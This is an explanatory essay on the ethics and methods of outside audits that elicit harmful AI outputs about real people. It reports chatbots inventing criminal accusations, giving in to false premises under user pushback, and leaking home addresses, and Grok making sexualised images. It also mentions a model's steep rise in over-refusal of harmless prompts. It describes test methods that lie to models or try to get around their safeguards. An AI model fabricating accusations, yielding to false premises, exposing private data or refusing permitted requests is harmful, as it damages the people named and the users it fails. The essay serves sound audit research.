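# Outside audits that elicit harmful AI outputs about real people: ethics and methods

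## What these audits test and whom they affect

In an outside audit, people who neither work for an AI model's developer nor take direction from it test the model and report what they find. The auditor may be an academic, a journalist or a campaign group. Some audits look at what a model produces about real people. The auditor types in someone's name, or asks a question likely to bring up a name, and checks whether the reply falsely accuses someone, reveals where they live, or depicts them in a degrading way. The model's reply is called an elicited output, as distinct from what users receive in ordinary use.

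Three parties have a stake in such a test. The auditor chooses the prompt and decides what to publish. The developer, meaning the company or body that makes the model or runs the service, can fix the fault and also writes the terms of use that the auditor accepted when opening an account. The person named is whoever the output is about, whether or not the auditor typed the name. That person usually does not know about the test and never agreed to it. An auditor who probes a chatbot for false accusations has to deal with the developer, much as a security researcher who probes a bank's website has to deal with the bank, but the chatbot test also puts a stranger's reputation at stake.

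### Three kinds of harmful output

The most familiar kind of harmful output is a false statement that damages a reputation. In December 2025 the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac went public about a Google "AI Overview", the machine-written summary that often appears at the top of search results, which had falsely described him as a sex offender. A First Nation north of Halifax cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the summary, according to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, and later publicly apologised to him. No auditor was involved, and MacIsaac found out when the people who had booked him confronted him with the text.

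A second kind is the disclosure of private facts, which does harm because the output is true. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, describes a late 2025 test in which the technology site Futurism gave Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct and current home addresses for at least 10 of them. The sample is small, and another set of names might well give a different rate. But Futurism also found that Grok frequently gave information nobody had asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses and accurate lists of relatives with their addresses, and that it often listed other people with similar names. The test therefore turned up details about well over 33 people.

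The third kind is a false or degrading image or voice. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the primary election. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) gives this example in its study of the legal remedies. Someone made that recording on purpose, and false images and voices often start with a user's instructions, whereas a chatbot can make a false accusation in answer to an innocent question. An audit of an image generator therefore mostly measures whether the service will produce such content on request, while an audit of a chatbot can measure how often it makes false claims without being asked to.

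These kinds of harmful output can overlap. For example, a wrong address is a false statement about one person, but someone else may well live there, and any unwelcome visitor would arrive at their home.

### Why models invent facts about people

A language model learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow others. This works well for things with patterns, such as spelling, but badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help to predict the next one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a mathematical bound. It shows that producing a true statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. A model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the judging task, less some correction terms that are small in cases like this one. Each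 person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so a model with no pattern to go on will judge birthdays badly and be wrong even more often when it produces them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate.

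Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing always the better strategy. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

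A made-up birthday does little damage, but a model can make up a criminal record in the same way. The risk is also uneven. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about things that do not exist, cites several earlier studies that found models are more likely to fabricate information about things that are rarer in their training data, as most people are.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) helps identify which little-known people are most exposed. It describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model since replaced by newer ones, that is on by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information. When the prompt contains a famous name, a feature that responds to familiar names switches that circuit off and the model answers. This mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The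 feature still switches off the refusal, and the model makes up something plausible. If newer models work similarly, which is plausible but would need checking, people with a faint public trace, such as a local councillor or a researcher with two published papers, are more at risk than celebrities or people with no public trace.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This helps when the facts are online under the right name, but it adds two kinds of error. The system may merge two people. MacIsaac later learned that the claims about him came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The system may also repeat a false page. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote on his personal website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating this as fact, he told Scientific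 American's podcast in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The same method could spread a damaging lie. An auditor who gets a false accusation from a search-connected chatbot has to find out whether the model invented it, mixed up two people or copied it, because the remedy differs in each case.

### When a false output is defamation

Terms from defamation law come up throughout the debate over these audits. A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact about someone, communicated to at least one other person, with some fault by whoever made it and harm to the person it concerns. Insults and opinions normally don't qualify, and neither do true statements, however damaging. Because a leaked home address is true, it falls under privacy law instead.

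Countries differ on how much fault a defamation claimant must prove. American law requires at least negligence, and in some cases "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Binns and Edwards explain that English law treats libel (written defamation) as strict liability, so the claimant need not show any intention. They add that anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author. This rule could apply to an auditor who prints a chatbot's false accusation in a report.

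Fault is hard to assess when a machine produces the statement. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, Wang and Musser discuss *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a radio host brought in Georgia after ChatGPT produced a fictitious legal complaint against him. OpenAI argued that no human can check every output in real time. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it knew its product sometimes invents things. Wang and Musser, writing as members of a New York University law clinic that filed a brief in the case, thought both positions too crude. The first would leave people with no remedy even when a company knows its tool keeps repeating the same false accusation, and the second would make it almost impossible to offer a chatbot at all. They suggested considering whether the developer could have chosen a safer design and whether it monitored the product properly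 after release. Under that approach, an outside audit could become evidence, because it may show that a falsehood recurs and that the developer had heard about it.

Courts have not settled whether developers are liable for false statements their chatbots make about people. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard. The judge spoke of "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). MacIsaac, who had also sued Google, for $1.5 million, dropped his case the same month, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Auditors need not wait for the courts, because a false accusation can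 lose someone a concert whether or not the developer is legally liable.

### Where prompting a chatbot fits among audits

This field takes the word "audit" more from social science than from accounting. US government economists developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the best-known version, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés from fictitious applicants, one called Emily and the other Lakisha, and count who gets a reply. Since the applicants differ only in name, a gap in replies points to discrimination. The employers do not know they are taking part, and the ethics of deceiving them is a separate debate.

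In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms and described five designs. They had search engines and recommendation systems in mind, years before the public had chatbots. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) added a sixth, the API audit (an API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another). The right-hand column below applies the designs to chatbots.

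| Design | What the auditor does | Nearest equivalent with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Inspecting the model's weights or training data, where outsiders can get them |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects results they agree to share | Collecting conversations that users donate |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries to the public site and records the replies | Running a list of prompts through the public chat page |
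| API audit | Does the same through the developer's programming interface | Sending the prompts to the model by script |
| Sock-puppet audit | Has programs impersonate users | Opening fake accounts with invented profiles and histories |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits real people as testers | Having volunteers enter set prompts from their own accounts |

Most tests of what chatbots produce about people are API or scraping audits, sometimes on a very small scale, with a reporter typing by hand. They become sock-puppet audits only when the auditor pretends to be a particular kind of user, for instance to see whether a chatbot gives out addresses more readily when the account seems to belong to a jealous ex-partner. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a sock puppet is at best a proxy for what real users experience. An auditor who sends the same question about two names and compares the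 answers is running something close to the old résumé experiment.

Emily and Lakisha, the applicants in that experiment, did not exist. The ethical concern in the classic audit study was for the employers, who lost time to fake applications and might end up looking as if they had broken the law. When an auditor asks a chatbot about a private individual, the developer is in the employer's position, but the person named is real. The older literature on audits offers much less guidance about that person.

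Developers test their own models, often before release, and some hire contractors to attack them, a practice known as red teaming. A contractor who works to the developer's brief is not an outside auditor, even if the firm is otherwise independent. The developer's testers can examine unreleased models and internal records that outsiders cannot see, but they need the company's permission to publish. The main reason for having outside audits is that outside auditors can publish without that permission.

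An outsider could also avoid prompting and study what ordinary users have already generated. This method, the noninvasive user audit, is morally attractive because the auditor causes no new accusation to appear. Sandvig and colleagues doubted whether it counts as an audit. They noted that without controlled variation it is hard to tell what caused a result, that the users who take part may not be the ones who matter, and that people are reluctant to share their activity on sensitive subjects. For outputs about private individuals, the sampling problem is probably the worst of these. Few users ask a chatbot about any given private individual, so even an enormous collection of donated conversations could contain almost nothing about the people whom models are most likely to get wrong.

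### Why a real name is hard to avoid

The remaining method is prompting, which requires a name. Germain could run his test without imposing on anyone, because he only wanted to learn whether chatbots would repeat a page he had planted. He used his own name, those of colleagues who had given permission, and some he made up. Other questions are harder to test this way. An invented person has no home address to leak, and it is unclear whether a model treats an invented name as it treats a real but obscure one. *PhantomBench* reports that models behave much the same on nonexistent concepts as on rare ones, which would favour invented names, though it covers concepts in general rather than people specifically. Anthropic's finding suggests the opposite, since the model refused when given a made-up name and problems arose with names it partly recognised.

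Some audits can rely on volunteers, who can check what a chatbot says about them and publish it freely. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter asked ChatGPT about himself and got back an old address and an old phone number. But volunteers tend to be journalists and researchers, who have far more text on the web than most people, so finding nothing harmful about them would be weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a school caretaker. Testing that requires asking about a caretaker. If the answer leads the developer to fix a fault, everyone the chatbot might have described benefits a little, but the caretaker alone bears the harm if the answer is an accusation that ends up in a dataset or a news story.

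## What an elicited output proves

Suppose an auditor asks about the caretaker, and the chatbot reports a criminal conviction that never happened. The answer proves that this model can produce this accusation in reply to this prompt. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, whether an ordinary user would see it, or how many other caretakers the model would falsely accuse. Answering these questions takes many more replies, and the results will depend heavily on the auditor's prompts.

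### How much of the accusation the auditor supplies

A prompt can contain anything from only a person's name to a complete accusation. The more of the accusation the auditor writes, the less the reply shows about what the model makes up by itself.

| Prompt | What the auditor supplies | What a false accusation in the reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request for a biography | A name | The model adds accusations that nobody hinted at |
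| Open request for wrongdoing within a group | An offence and a group, often with a number of examples | The model attaches the offence to real people |
| Loaded question | A name and a suspicion | The model turns a suspicion into a statement of fact |
| False-premise prompt | A name and an untrue claim, taken for granted | The model accepts a user's mistake and builds on it |
| Direct order to write a falsehood | The whole accusation | The service has no working safeguard against this use |

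If a request is neutral, any accusation in the output must have come from the model or from a page it retrieved, so this is the strongest evidence an audit can produce. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used a method close to this in 2026. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several of Google's Gemini models. They found 39 major errors in five months. Most concerned pictures and video, but some attributed words or actions to named politicians. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

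An open request leaves the choice of person to the model. In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotations. One example named Jonathan Turley, another law professor, and cited an article that did not exist. Turley publicised the case in USA Today. Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* argues that a model asked for five examples will produce five, even if it has to invent one. An auditor can test this fair objection by asking the same question without a number and checking whether the inventions disappear, which would show that the quota caused them.

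Asking whether someone has ever been in trouble with the police raises a suspicion without asserting anything. A model with no information can easily answer correctly by saying it has none, but it may change its answer if the user pushes. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test of five chatbots on questions such as whether a film contains a certain scene. When the user pushed, many models that would normally answer correctly agreed that the scene existed and made up its content.

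A false-premise prompt goes further and treats the untrue claim as settled, for instance by asking how a lawsuit ended when there was no lawsuit. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports and then changed one detail in some of the questions. Four leading chatbots answered 88 to 96 per cent of the original questions correctly, but only 19 to 70 per cent of the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64 per cent of the time. These questions covered the news in general, and the rate for private individuals could be higher or lower. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models challenge a false statement less often when the user attributes it to a textbook than to a friend, so two auditors could test the same falsehood and get quite different rates.

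When an auditor orders a model to write a falsehood, the audit tests only whether the service refuses. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, prompted voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT Voice complied 45 per cent of the time and Gemini Live 50 per cent, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. These results are useful for understanding propaganda, but they are not evidence that any of these services would invent such a claim.

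NewsGuard's regular audits of chatbots mix these levels. According to Euronews (2025), they test ten false claims with three styles of prompt: one neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that tries to get around the safeguards. The overall failure rate was 35 per cent in August 2025, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at more than 28 per cent for January 2026. A 35 per cent rate would be alarming if it came from the neutral prompts, but much less surprising if it came mostly from prompts that try to get around the safeguards. Auditors should publish a separate rate for each style of prompt.

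### Whether auditors manufacture the harm

Developers often respond to an audit by blaming the auditor for the output. When Robby Starbuck sued Google, a company spokesperson said that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", according to Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025). Above the Law made a similar complaint about Volokh's test, and also objected that nobody knew how many searches Volokh had run before one produced a false accusation.

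Ordinary users often ask bad questions too, which is a good answer to the complaint about wording. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) points out that they misremember names, mix up events and take disputed claims for granted. An employer who half remembers a rumour about an applicant may well type it as fact. Users don't need creative prompts to get a harmful output either, since the people who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert had only read a search summary. This answer works for loaded questions and false premises, but less well for direct orders, because someone who orders a lie already knows the output is false.

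Still, the reply only establishes that people ask such questions, not how often. An audit measures the chance of a false accusation given a certain prompt. The total harm also depends on how many users type something like it, which the developer can see in its logs and the auditor can't. For example, a model might accept a false premise 20 per cent of the time, but only one query in 10,000 about a person might contain one. If the same model also makes a false accusation in response to one neutral query in 1,000, the neutral queries will produce about fifty times as many false accusations. Auditors tend to focus on the prompt with the high error rate, though other prompts may do more harm in total.

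The complaint about repeated searching is the more serious of the two. If a model makes a false accusation once in 100 replies, an auditor who sends 100 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Publishing only that reply makes a rare fault look typical. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the prompts beforehand and publishing how many replies were harmless.

A chatbot's own account of a fault doesn't establish whether the fault exists. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Starbuck's suit cites a Gemini reply describing the model as having a dangerous tendency to fabricate information about him. That reply is itself an elicited output. The model normally has no access to its conversations with other users, and its reply could describe a fault it doesn't have.

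A false answer also doesn't show what a model will do when the same falsehood bears on a decision. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the planted falsehood 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the choice that fit the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. So an auditor who gets a chatbot to repeat a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction hasn't shown that the chatbot would reject that person's rental application.

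### Running the test

Before sending anything, the auditor should write down the prompts, the number of repeats and what counts as an accusation. They should then enter each prompt in a new session with the memory feature off, because a chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation and sometimes on previous conversations. Volokh withdrew one result because earlier queries might have influenced it.

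The same prompt can also produce different replies, so one reply is only one of many possible ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, sent every prompt to every model five times, and cites his own earlier work in which five repeats were enough to detect only large differences. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, instead set the models' randomness to its minimum, where the service allowed it, and tested up to five wordings of each statement. Varying the wording guards against a result that depends on one phrase. An auditor who wants to know what users see should keep the normal settings and vary the wording as well.

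Every reply needs a date and, where possible, an exact model version. Full Fact's test shows why. Full Fact reached the models through their programming interfaces, and OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. But by then Full Fact's corrections were online and some of the models were using them, so Google's retest can't show what a user would have seen on the original day. Full Fact also could not tell which versions people were getting in the apps. The programming interface usually gives an auditor better records and the public chat page gives a more realistic test, so it makes sense to run at least some prompts through both.

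Auditors also need proof that web search ran. Żatuchin asked four chatbots to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities, and requested a live search every time. The first 600 calls to OpenAI's model went through an interface that did not support search for that model and gave no warning. Żatuchin noticed and reran them, but 137 of the 600 new replies cited no source. Whether search runs can change the results a great deal. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots that answered 89 to 97 per cent of news questions correctly with search answered only 51 to 61 per cent correctly without it. Testing without search is legitimate, and it helps to separate what a model invents from what it copies, but the auditor has to say whether search was on.

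### Checking the accusation and the person

Getting the same accusation ten times doesn't make it more likely to be true. Staufer and Morehouse asked eight models about 50 attributes of famous people and of people who do not exist, and found that the models often gave the same wrong answer very consistently. Many, for example, kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand someone used. Auditors therefore need to check each accusation against something outside the model.

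Some accusations include details that make them easy to disprove. Turley could point out that the cited article did not exist and that the class trip it supposedly described never took place. Proving that a private individual has no conviction in any court is much harder, and searching court records would intrude on that person. Often an auditor can record only that they found no support for the claim in the places they checked.

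The claim may also be true of somebody else. Żatuchin's results show how easily a search-connected chatbot mixes up namesakes. Some replies about Warsaw relied on dealerships in Warsaw, Indiana, and some about Dublin cited businesses in Dublin, Ohio. Of the 2,400 replies, 182 cited at least one business from an American town that shares its name with the European city. Excluding the Americans lowered the share of Irish replies that named an individual from 28.3 to 22.9 per cent. OpenAI's model responded to 66 of its 105 Irish calls with a question about which city the user meant, while the other three models answered anyway.

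Firms named after their founders cause a similar problem. They made up about 13 per cent of what looked like people's names in Żatuchin's data, and 48 per cent among Irish replies. A report that a regulator had fined such a firm could easily read as an accusation against the founder. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, only 4.5 per cent of errors attributed a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, but the questions came from news stories that identified the people involved. A question about someone with a common name gives the chatbot much less information about who is meant.

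An auditor can check whether a reply is about the person in the prompt by comparing the town, age and employer in the reply with that person's. If the only identifying detail in the reply is a common name, there may be no way to tell whom it is about.

### Counting refusals and hedged answers

Audits need to count refusals separately. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that in NewsGuard's audits, the share of prompts that got a false claim in reply rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, while refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. Among the prompts that chatbots did not refuse, the share of false answers rose by about a third, from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent. Much of the overall increase came from chatbots answering questions that they used to decline.

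Hedged answers are harder to classify. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models that correct a false assertion often mix the correction with agreement, so a user may miss the correction. A reply can also reject the premise and still be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false premises in the Stanford test but answered only 55 per cent of the questions correctly. In one of Full Fact's cases, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of a rumoured dispute, but then made up a similar dispute involving someone else.

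Auditors can label each reply by whether it states an accusation as fact, states it with a disclaimer, corrects the premise, refuses, or asks who is meant. A reply may need more than one label. Software can do a first sort, but someone should read every reply that might contain an accusation. When Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models classify 1,497 errors, all three agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them.

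### How much twenty repeats are worth

Repeating a prompt usually adds less information than trying a new one, because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Żatuchin sent each of 120 prompts to four models five times, for 2,400 calls in total, and measured an intraclass correlation of 0.258 between replies to the same prompt. A correlation of 0 would mean that a repeat adds as much information as a new prompt, while 1 would mean that all 20 replies to a prompt agree and the last 19 add nothing.

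The design effect turns this correlation into the factor by which the sample shrinks:

design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.258 = 5.90

Dividing 2,400 by 5.90 leaves an effective sample of 407. The models named an individual in 25.8 per cent of replies, and the margin of error on that figure grows from about 1.8 percentage points to about 4.3. (The interval Żatuchin prints beside the overall rate, 24.1 to 27.6 per cent, is the narrow, uncorrected one.)

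The correction matters even more when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about 30 people, 20 times each, and gets no false accusation in 600 replies. If the true rate is *p* and the replies are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power of 600. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/600, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.5 per cent. But if replies about the same person have a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 5.75 and the effective sample is 104. The upper bound then rises from 0.5 per cent to 3/104, or about 2.9 per cent.

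The 0.25 is only an assumption, and an audit that finds no accusations can't be used to estimate the correlation. The true correlation may well be higher, because Żatuchin's 20 replies came from four different models, and 20 replies from a single model would probably resemble each other more. In the extreme case, a model either always accuses a given person or never does, so 600 replies give only as much information as 30, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

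The auditor can do better with the same 600 calls by asking about more people. With the correlation still at 0.25, the bounds are:

| People × calls each | Effective sample | Upper bound if no accusations appear |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 20 | 104 | 2.9% |
| 60 × 10 | 185 | 1.6% |
| 120 × 5 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 × 1 | 600 | 0.5% |

It is therefore statistically better to ask about many people a few times each, but the auditor then risks generating accusations against 600 people when 30 might have been enough. None of these bounds applies to the wider public unless the auditor drew the names from it at random.

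### What a fixed list of names misses

Żatuchin also searched the replies for the names of 939 professionals compiled from LinkedIn and found 128 matches. A separate set of rules, which looked for any individual's name, found 1,876 mentions, so the list's matches were equal to 6.8 per cent of that total. For Poland, the list matched no one in 600 replies, although the rules found that 31.3 per cent of those replies named an individual. Anyone relying on the list would have concluded that chatbots never recommend individual Polish professionals. Żatuchin, whose company sells this kind of measurement, dropped the list as the main measure even though its results were more useful for marketing.

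The same mistake is easy to make in a test for accusations. An auditor who asks about wrongdoing in a profession and then searches the replies for 50 chosen names will miss accusations against anyone else. A list can show what a chatbot produces about the people on it, if the matching works. Żatuchin's software could not match names that began with an accented capital, so it missed one car salesperson who appeared in 19 replies. The rules that replaced the list found only 62 per cent of the mentions that the list had caught. For an audit of a few hundred replies, reading them all is safer.

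### A developer's own defamation test

Few developers publish tests of what their models produce about private individuals. One exception is the team behind Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a manual test of "private person defamation" that the team ran before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026. The scenario was a user who looks up a real person and gets damaging information that is partly wrong.

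The test had two parts. In one, the team used a two-stage prompt that presupposed a lawsuit that had never taken place. In the other, it looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a private individual but wrong about that person's life. The team ran both parts in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and included Serbian because there is relatively little training data in it.

The results varied a lot between languages and between names. The models refused to write about the person in the vast majority of cases, and the remaining replies included disclaimers or were too vague to link to a real person. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. The team judged this an improvement on other widely used open models and went ahead with the release.

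The Serbian result is the most useful part, because an audit in English alone would have missed it. It also fits the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, in which every chatbot did worst in Hindi. But Xu and colleagues report the outcome only in words, and "almost always" could describe 19 replies out of 20 or 990 out of 1,000. They don't give the number of people, prompts or replies, or the figures behind the comparison with other models, so an outsider can't calculate or bound the rate.

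The refusals are also hard to interpret. On a separate test of mostly harmless prompts that look harmful, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6 per cent of the time after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent of the time in the released version. Some of those prompts should be refused, and Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. Still, the model may refuse to discuss private individuals partly because it now refuses so much else. An auditor could check by asking it harmless questions about the same people.

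Staufer and Morehouse come closer to a usable count for ordinary people. They tested GPT-4o on the names of 303 EU residents, who could check the replies. The model got 11 of 50 attributes right at least 60 per cent of the time, among them hair colour, languages spoken and sexual orientation, though it could guess some of these from the name alone. They measured personal details and did not look for accusations. An auditor could put the Apertus lawsuit question to volunteers like these, if they were willing to see an invented lawsuit with their own name on it.

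## Whose name goes into the prompt

The choice of name determines who bears the risk of a test. A volunteer can agree beforehand to see an invented lawsuit about herself, but a caretaker whose name the auditor found on a school's website has no warning. The choice also limits what the test can find, because a chatbot's answer depends on what its training data and the web contain about that person.

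| Name in the prompt | What it can measure | What it cannot measure | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own | Whether a fault exists, with facts the auditor can check at once | How often the fault affects people with less text online | The auditor |
| Willing colleagues | Whether a safeguard protects an ordinary face, voice or name | Rates for the public | The colleagues, who may find it hard to say no at work |
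| Recruited volunteers | Rates for ordinary people, who can confirm the facts | Very rare faults, unless thousands sign up | The volunteers |
| Public figures | Special protections for famous people | How the service treats everyone else | The public figure, and the public if a convincing fake gets out |
| Private individuals without consent | What a user would get by looking up a stranger | Often whether the answer is true, since the auditor can't ask | The person named, who doesn't know about the test |
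| The dead | False claims about a life with a closed record | Leaks of current addresses | Surviving relatives |
| Invented names | How a model treats groups, and what it adds when it has no information | Leaks, and errors that mix true details with false ones | Anyone who happens to have the name |

The last column is never quite complete, because chatbots confuse people who share a name. A reporter who asks about herself may get an accusation that better fits a namesake who did not agree to the audit.

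### Nine reporters and 33 private individuals

Two tests of Grok, about a month apart, handled this choice in opposite ways.

In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of women and some children, Elon Musk's social network X restricted the images that the chatbot Grok could post publicly. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, then tested what Grok would still produce. They submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. For each request, they made up a story in which the photo showed a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and The Independent ran a fuller text as *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*.

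Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person. Five days after first asking for comment, they ran a second round of 43 prompts and got sexualised images for 29. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

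Reuters could not tell whether the drop from 82 to 67 per cent came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance is plausible because two rounds of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten if nothing had changed, even if every prompt counted as independent.

Everyone in the photographs belonged to the team. The published account does not say what the nine agreed to, such as whether each of them saw the prompts beforehand or could withdraw a picture, so readers have to infer consent from the arrangement. The reporters also did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could have fallen under American laws on intimate images. The test therefore can't show whether Grok would have gone further, but the milder requests were enough to show that the new restrictions left a large gap.

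The reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, when by all appearances they had. Grok had no way to detect the lie, so its replies are good evidence of how it would treat a photograph of someone who really had refused. The same method can test most safeguards against abuse, because they respond to what the user tells the service, whether or not it is true.

In December 2025, Futurism tested Grok by asking for the addresses of 33 private individuals, which put the risk on those people. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that ten queries returned correct current home addresses, seven returned old addresses and four returned accurate work addresses. In a dozen cases, Grok gave addresses and other details of people Futurism wasn't looking for. It flatly declined once. These figures add up to 34, so at least one query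 must have been counted twice. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable requests.

Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose the 33 names. She does not say whether any of the 33 people agreed to the test or heard about it afterwards, or what Futurism did with the addresses, phone numbers and lists of relatives it collected. The article names none of the 33, and its screenshots are censored. She also does not explain how Futurism knew which addresses were current. If the staff knew these people, they could have asked for permission; otherwise, they presumably had to look up strangers' addresses elsewhere to check Grok's answers.

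The Reuters approach would have worked here too. Testing for address leaks requires a real person's address, but that person can be a volunteer, who can quickly confirm whether the address is right. Journalists are a poor sample for many questions but a better one for this, because Sherman noted that Futurism's screenshots showed at least some of the addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Data brokers draw heavily on public records, which cover caretakers as well as reporters. Tests on a few dozen willing employees, relatives and friends could have shown that Grok gives out home addresses, and nobody would have ended up in a reporter's files without knowing it.

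### When a willing subject is not enough

A person's consent to an audit covers only what the auditor can control. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, studied 20 websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. They decided against uploading a picture of any real person, including members of their own team, celebrities, and people in stock photos that were already public. They called the site operators "potentially adversarial entities", and nobody can give informed consent to whatever such an operator might do with a photo.

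Instead, the researchers went through each site page by page, recording what it advertised, when it asked for a login or proof of age, and what it told users about consent. They found that 19 of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women and that only half mentioned that the user should have the subject's permission. They admit that the advertised features may differ from the real ones. But a site's sales pitch is good evidence of what its customers want, and the researchers could collect it without victimising anyone. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by the network analysis company Graphika, takes a similar approach to services of this kind and states that the company tested none of them.

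Reuters uploaded its own reporters' faces and Gibson's team refused to, but both choices may have been right. Reuters was testing Grok, which belongs to a large company that regulators can investigate and that was already under pressure over these images, and its reporters asked for pictures that stopped short of nudity. Gibson's team was studying nudification sites, which may have no known owner and whose basic product is the most harmful image they can make.

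The finding about women also bears on the Reuters numbers. Two-thirds of the Reuters team were men, and the account doesn't separate the results by sex. If Grok responds differently to prompts about men and women, the 45 out of 55 may not describe the people most at risk. An audit with more women would answer the question better, but it would also expose more women to degrading pictures of themselves. An auditor can't fully resolve this tradeoff, but can let each volunteer choose which prompts to allow and have someone outside the chain of command do the asking.

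### What a famous voice leaves untested

Two groups tested some of the same voice-cloning services with different kinds of people, which allows an unusually clean comparison. These services take a short recording of someone and produce new speech in that person's voice.

*Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested six voice-cloning tools with the voices of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union. Researchers tested each tool with each politician's voice on five false statements, about subjects such as a candidate's health, misuse of campaign money and whether to vote, for a total of 240 tests. They counted a clip as a failure only if at least two of them agreed that it could mislead people. They counted 193 failures, or 80 per cent.

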